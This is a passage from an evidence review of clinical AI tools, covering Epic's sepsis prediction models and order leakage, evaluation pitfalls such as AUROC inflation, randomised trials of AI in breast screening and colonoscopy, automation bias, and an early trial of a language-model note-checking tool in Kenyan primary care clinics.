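Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the model's score rises because the record now contains the order, and at 2:55 the patient meets the formal definition. A study that counts every score before 2:55 would credit the model with a 35-minute warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Tests can also reflect a doctor's suspicion. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and doctors measure it mostly in patients they are worried about.

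Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

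| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The model also has less data early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the time of the first sepsis-related order, and 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps 0.06 of the drop in Epic's model reflects reliance on clinicians' orders. Deleting the orders from patients' records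 and recalculating the scores would be a more direct test.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had linked the model to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and to patients getting antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

The 44% figure comes from a before-and-after study. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study highly vulnerable to bias. The before-and-after study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more alert to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's chance of survival improves.

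The 40-minute figure is better supported, because it matches a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* confirms that the trial used Epic's model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the results for 598 patients with sepsis. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. According to Hospital Healthcare, neither hospital deaths nor length of stay differed significantly.

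A model that ranks patients poorly before doctors suspect sepsis can still speed up treatment once they do. The MetroHealth alert also went to a pharmacist, who could get antibiotics sooner to a patient the doctor was already worried about. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much the model's predictions contributed.

### Version 2 at four health systems

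Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it to its own past patients. Dutta and colleagues note that the inputs still include medications and procedures, so clinicians' suspicions could still affect the score. In *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the updated model had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running version 2, while more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1.

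Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four health systems, using the scores it produced in live care. They counted both emergency department visits and hospital stays. At each site they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
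| AUROC before clinicians' first sepsis-related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold, and because the patients were the same, easier cases do not explain the improvement. Local tuning may explain part of it, since every site tuned version 2 before switching it on. Wong and colleagues could not say how well version 2 would have done without tuning.

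A hospital cannot copy another's alert threshold, because the score is not a probability and its meaning changes from one hospital to another. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but at Michigan the threshold had to be as low as 14 to reach the same sensitivity.

The first-hour rule comes from Epic, which advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count result is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition in that hour without a result. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores a hospital would use, but the excluded patients also had sepsis, and no usable score could have warned staff about them. The last row of the table counts them as missed, which lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

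Leakage appears to be a smaller problem in version 2 than in version 1. Using only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. When version 2 caught a case, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. However, staff could see the alerts, and an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common than before version 2 arrived, which suggests this feedback had a small effect. But version 1 had already been raising alerts at all four sites, so the earlier figures were also subject to this feedback.

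### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 in silent mode on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. They analysed the same scores in three ways, with an alert threshold of 25:

| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
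|---|---|---|---|
| One score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Every hour's prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Every hour's prediction, alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 | not reported | not reported |

The first analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for those who did not. Patients without sepsis had a median hospital stay of only 4.7 hours, so they had fewer chances to reach a high score.

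This effect would give a model that produces random numbers an AUROC of 0.63 instead of 0.5. At 15-minute intervals, eight hours contain 32 scores and 4.7 hours contain about 19. If one patient has 32 random scores and another has 19, each of the 51 is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with 32 has the higher maximum with probability 32/51, or 0.63. Real scores change slowly, and many Tufts patients developed sepsis within their first eight hours, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

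The same method can also make a model look worse than it is. In Kamran and colleagues' study of version 1, patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that is 15 scores for a typical patient with sepsis and 258 for one without. With those counts, random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.05, which may help explain why version 1's AUROC was below 0.5. The simple comparison model had the same disadvantage, so the comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than either AUROC.

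The highest-score method also discards information about alerts. If a patient with sepsis sets off six false alerts on Monday and one correct alert on Wednesday, the method counts the patient as a success and omits the false alerts, which would affect how the staff who answered them judge the model.

In their second analysis, Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission. For each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. They therefore compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. By the fifth hour, half of the patients without sepsis had gone home, and the model had to rank those who were ill enough to stay. This task is harder and closer to the one staff face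 when an alert appears.

Many hospitals mute alerts for a time after staff dismiss one. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that muting lowered the AUROC to 0.53 because patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts, which silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. The 0.53 measures the model and muting rule together, and it may understate their usefulness, since a nurse who checks a patient after one alert may keep watching that patient while later alerts are muted.

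Wong and colleagues also analysed individual predictions, but found a much smaller gap. When they asked whether sepsis began within 12 hours of each prediction, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 across the four sites, only 0.04 to 0.07 below the figures per patient. Two differences probably account for much of the contrast with Tufts:

- The four sites had tuned the model to their own patients, whereas Tufts used Epic's general version.
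- Wong and colleagues reported one AUROC for the predictions from all hours at each site. This allows comparisons between a patient about to develop sepsis in the emergency department and someone recovering on the tenth day of a stay, which are easier than comparisons within the same hour.

No study has changed one of these at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The two methods give closer results for the burden on staff. At the four sites, between 3% and 5% of alerts came within the 12 hours before sepsis, so staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Muting reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. These figures are the relevant ones for an alert that interrupts a doctor. The result per patient is more useful to a hospital that wants a daily list of people to watch, because being on the list at any time before sepsis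 starts may be enough.

### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. They evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, from Medicare's quality measure for American hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis nationally.

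| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to start | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Median warning before the start | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 cases but ranked patients best under SEP-1. But SEP-1 cases were also the rarest, and the positive predictive value was lower for SEP-1 (7%) than for Sepsis-3 (11%). Depending on the definition of sepsis, a vendor could therefore quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model, hospitals and patients.

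Including people who went home from the emergency department also raises the AUROC. They made up 68% of the visits, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The same effect may contribute to the differences between Wong and colleagues' sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and a median visit of about five hours, while Michigan had the lowest and a median visit of about 22 hours. Version 1 showed a similar pattern, doing worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

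Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran and colleagues' test for leakage and concluded that version 2 was not significantly less accurate before clinicians recognised sepsis. This result is less informative for Sepsis-3 because they timed the start of sepsis at the culture or the antibiotics, so removing scores after those orders could hardly change anything. When they removed scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. The fall in AUROC may therefore reflect a change in patients as well as leakage.

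### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got a quick answer

Another American system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has evidence on deaths as well as accuracy. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that its developers used five years of records from three hospitals. The deployed version raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which makes false alarms less likely but gives less warning. Across 469,419 visits to five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians recorded evaluations of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of these. The 38% is not directly comparable with the positive predictive values for Epic's model, because the clinicians who saw the TREWS alerts also decided whether they were right.

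The TREWS cohort study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Its main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly were less likely to die than the rest.

This comparison may be confounded, because clinicians did not choose at random which alerts to answer first. Suppose answering promptly has no effect on survival. Of 2,000 flagged patients, half have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 40% of the others.

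| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 700 | 400 | 150 | 13.6% |
| No prompt confirmation | 300 | 600 | 150 | 16.7% |

Prompt confirmation appears to reduce deaths by three percentage points, although it had no effect. The bias could also be in the other direction if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside or for how busy the ward was. A team that answers alerts quickly may also be quick to give antibiotics and fluids and to call for help when there is no alert.

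Because both groups had TREWS, the comparison would estimate only the benefit of responding promptly to its alerts, even if there were no confounding. A hospital deciding whether to install TREWS needs to know how patients would fare without it.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Results are available from randomised trials of machine-learning sepsis alerts, including the one at MetroHealth. The 2026 review also describes a trial in a Thai hospital that analysed 574 patients with sepsis. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

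A trial in four children's emergency departments found no benefit from an alert that predicts septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes the trial's stepped-wedge design, in which departments switch on the alert in random order until all are using it. The researchers hoped the alert would lead doctors to treat more children before shock began. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the rates of early treatment were 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it. The alert also had no material effect on shock or the time to antibiotics.

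None of these three trials established that a machine-learning alert reduces deaths, and none tested version 2 of Epic's model. The best evidence on deaths comes from SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial on hospital wards that Critical Care Reviews summarises. It tested an electronic alert based on a short bedside checklist instead of machine learning. Patients on wards with the alert had lower in-hospital mortality over 90 days, according to the headline of *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. A hospital that wants to reduce deaths from sepsis therefore has stronger evidence for the checklist-based alert than for either of Epic's models, regardless of the models' AUROCs.

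## Randomised trials in screening and image reading

Screening and image reading have produced far more randomised trials of AI than sepsis care has. Colonoscopy alone accounts for more than 40, and one breast screening trial enrolled over 100,000 women. Because these trials assign patients to AI-supported care at random, any differences between the groups at the start should be due to chance, including differences that nobody recorded. Random assignment avoids the problem that Eisemann and colleagues faced in PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use the AI.

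A trial also tests the AI together with the people who use it. Radiologists may ignore correct warnings, recall healthy women because of wrong ones, or read less carefully because they trust the software. These reactions affect the result, so it can differ greatly from what the model's own accuracy would suggest.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally attend. After the radiographer had taken each mammogram, software assigned it to a group. The women and the radiographers did not know the assignment, but the radiologists did.

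In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in European programmes. In the other group, the AI product Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened next:

| Score | Readers | What the radiologists had |
|---|---|---|
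| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, plus an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the marks only after reading the images without them. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

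The software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI group, and these were given standard reading instead. The researchers still counted the women in the AI group. This practice, called intention-to-treat analysis, preserves the randomised groups. It is also realistic, because a programme that adopts the software will have failures too.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

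| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

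Screening in the AI group detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with almost no increase in false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, because only 7% of the mammograms scored 10 and needed a second reader. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 readings an hour, this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work over the first 80,000 women.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

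The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. More than nine in ten women in the AI group had no second reader, so the researchers first needed to check whether screening had become less safe.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Given the expected saving in work, the investigators chose a margin of 20% more interval cancers. The control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would mean about 35 more per 100,000.

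The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. But the interval extends from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a 12% reduction and quotes a radiologist who calls it clinically relevant.

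The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group:

- AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

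Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. A method that found many harmless tumours would raise sensitivity in the same way.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group across screening and follow-up. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of tumours. Chance may explain some of the extra cancers in the AI group, and the rest must be tumours that would otherwise have been found later or not at all.

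Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the additional cancers mattered. Invasive cancers rose from 217 to 270, and aggressive triple-negative cancers from 6 to 16. Each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to stay harmless. But intermediate-grade cases rose from 20 to 29, which the researchers accept could add to overdiagnosis.

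*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the additional cancers found in the AI group suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small size does not rule out overdiagnosis, since a slow-growing tumour may stay small for the rest of a woman's life. Later screening rounds would be more informative, because if the AI brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next round.

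A fall in large tumours would also be good evidence. Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 82 tumours of stage T2 or above (mostly over 20 mm) and the control group had 96. The difference favours AI, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Its outcomes are all surrogates, though interval cancers are closer to what matters to patients than detection is. Guidelines differ on how to use AI in the meantime. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) treat it as an optional aid because long-term outcomes are unknown. Their guidance in *ESR Essentials*, written for the European Society of Breast Imaging, predates the interval cancer results. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers.

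Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, has a more demanding main outcome, the number of advanced cancers over 27 months. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the trial randomly offered an MRI scan to some of the women who had a clear mammogram but a high AI score. Because every participant had a high score, the trial tests the benefit of an MRI for women the AI selects, but does not compare AI with another way of selecting them.

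### Colonoscopy: more adenomas, uncertain benefit

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspected growths on the live video. Most trials of it measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Early trials found that AI substantially increased the detection of adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which the detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients. In the Repici trial, the gain was concentrated in small growths. The share of patients in whom an adenoma of 5 mm or less was detected rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share for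 adenomas of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%.

A meta-analysis of 44 trials, summarised in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of eight percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where doctors examined each patient twice in a row, the first examination missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports a much smaller gain for advanced growths, the ones most likely to matter, which were found in 11.5% of patients without AI and 12.7% with it.

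Some later trials found weaker effects. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* tested the EndoMind system with ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with the system and 32.9% without it. With 914 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about eight, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect.

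In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan, at centres whose doctors already found many adenomas. Adenoma detection with the software was non-inferior to detection without it, and was significantly higher only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up colonoscopies.

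Differences in doctors' existing skill could explain some of the variation between trials, and so could differences between products. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, estimates that one product increased the adenoma detection rate by 26% in relative terms and another by 15%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

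Researchers disagree about whether finding more adenomas helps patients. The detection rate became a standard measure of quality because removing adenomas can prevent cancer, but it counts a patient with a 3 mm adenoma the same as a patient with a 20 mm one. A careful doctor is likely to find more adenomas of every size. Software may raise the rate mainly by pointing out tiny ones, in which case the rate could rise without a matching fall in cancer.

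The American Gastroenterological Association's *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025) estimated that, for every 10,000 people, detection software would lead to 11 fewer bowel cancers, two fewer deaths from bowel cancer and 635 more surveillance colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence on cancers and deaths as very low and made no recommendation for or against the software.

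A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* worked with the AGA on the same review of the data. The BMJ panel recommended against the software (The Hospitalist, 2025). The two panels therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether a small and uncertain benefit justifies the additional procedures.

### An electrocardiogram alert and deaths

Few trials of image reading measure what happens to patients. Sánchez describes a stroke trial in which software detected blocked arteries on brain scans and alerted the team. Clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner, but with 243 treated patients the trial was too small to show whether they recovered better.

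In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), Lin and colleagues report a trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. They tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. Doctors in the intervention group received the model's report, plus a warning if the model rated the patient as high-risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

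The confidence interval only just excludes no effect, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. It is more believable because the reduction in deaths occurred mainly among high-risk patients (hazard ratio 0.69), the only ones who triggered a warning. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care than those in the control group. But the trial cannot show which part of that care prevented deaths, and a hospital without spare intensive care beds might not see the same benefit.

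### Who loses when the average improves

A trial's main result is an average, so it can conceal harm to some patients, just as good overall sensitivity can conceal poor sensitivity in a subgroup. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40). Lobular tumours can be subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to appear between screenings. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.48 to 1.23. Hernström and colleagues note that a Spanish study found a similar pattern, also with small numbers. They add that a retrospective study did not find that lobular cancers tend to get low AI scores.

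AI-supported screening poses the greatest risk to women whose tumours the AI overlooks. When the AI gives a mammogram a low score, only one radiologist reads it, knowing that the AI rated cancer unlikely. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. The interval cancer rate includes tumours missed this way, and overall it stayed within the non-inferiority margin, but it does not show whether particular women did worse than they would have with two readers.

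MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so researchers cannot use its data to check for the kind of gaps between groups found in chest X-ray classifiers.

### A new version of the same product

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 stored mammograms from Norway's screening programme.

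| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false alarms that scored 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All mammograms that scored 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The new version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at recognising those they had missed. The number of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed almost the same because 23 women's scores rose to 10 while 24 fell below it. Among cancers found at screening, 58 scores rose to 10 and 11 fell below it. Under MASAI's rules, women whose scores fell below 10 would have one reader instead of two.

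Larsen and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 might find even more cancers than MASAI did. It might also cause more false alarms, since it gave the highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Only a study of radiologists using version 2.1 could show whether it has these effects.

Even the same version can produce different scores elsewhere. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 10.1% of the Norwegian mammograms but only 7.2% of those in MASAI. The Norwegian centres used Siemens machines and screened women aged 50 to 69, whereas MASAI used GE machines and included women from the age of 40. A Norwegian programme that copied MASAI's rules would need more second readings and save less work than MASAI did.

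The workflow also matters. In the German study described earlier, detection rose by 9.5% with Transpara as a third reader. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that MASAI's larger increase may be due to its software or to its radiologists seeing the AI's scores and marks while reading. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, and most were highly experienced.

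The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI system on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This would let researchers detect a version that was much worse at finding cancer, without running a new trial.

### Readers misled by the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

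| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But these figures compare bad advice with good advice, so if good advice helped, they overstate the harm of bad advice compared with no advice. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of real products, and the radiologists knew their mistakes would not harm patients.

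In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the study does not show how often this happens in practice. It does suggest that a missing mark can mislead a reader as much as a wrong one.

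MASAI's designers tried to benefit from this bias. Lång and colleagues expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to miss cancers. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. This shows that they could reject a warning, but not that they could spot a cancer after a low score. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on AI could grow if radiologists come to regard it as safe.

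### Unassisted skill

Doctors who get used to AI might also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues tested this at four Polish colonoscopy centres by comparing procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced computer-aided detection. According to Sánchez, the adenoma detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

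The 19 doctors were experienced, and the fall remained after statistical adjustment. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in season, workload or staffing could explain the fall. The patients who still had a colonoscopy without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones, for example if doctors tended to use the software in people more likely to have adenomas. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last.

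A randomised trial could test this directly by assigning some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then comparing the two groups with the software switched off.

If AI weakens doctors' unassisted skill, it could also distort ordinary trials in which the same doctors treat both groups. Their performance in the control group would decline, exaggerating the benefit of the AI. MASAI shows no sign of this. Its radiologists read for both groups, and the control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the programme's usual rate.

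### Reporting and reviews of AI trials

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow it state which version of the AI they tested, how they selected and handled its inputs, what expertise its users needed, and how its output contributed to decisions. They also describe any analysis of the AI's errors. A hospital can use these details to judge how closely its own product and workflow match those in the trial.

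*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han et al., 2024) reviewed 86 trials and found that 70 (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome. Most of these outcomes concerned diagnostic yield or performance, and most trials had a single centre. The success rate may be high partly because favourable results are more likely to be published.

Sánchez's October 2026 review finds that trials support the benefits of AI in narrow detection tasks, while evidence of harm comes mainly from small or non-randomised studies. Sánchez cautions against treating this difference as evidence of safety, because researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm.

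## Randomised trials of language-model assistants

How useful a language model is depends on what people type into it and what they do with the reply. Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. Most trials of language models have used written cases. One of the first trials to measure patient outcomes took place in Kenya.

### A tool that checks notes in Nairobi

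Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree, and often have no specialist to consult. In 2024 Penda gave them a button that sent their notes to a language model for comment, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

The next version of the tool, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The notes go with a prompt that summarises clinical guidelines, and the model returns a suggestion and a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is a bell that the officer may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because officers find it awkward to change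 a plan they have already explained to the patient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinical officers who had an AI decision-support tool with those who did not. Independent physicians checked notes from the visits for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error | Implied error rate without the tool |
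|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% |

The last column follows from the other two. Avoiding one diagnostic error every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% relative reduction, the original rate was about 35%.

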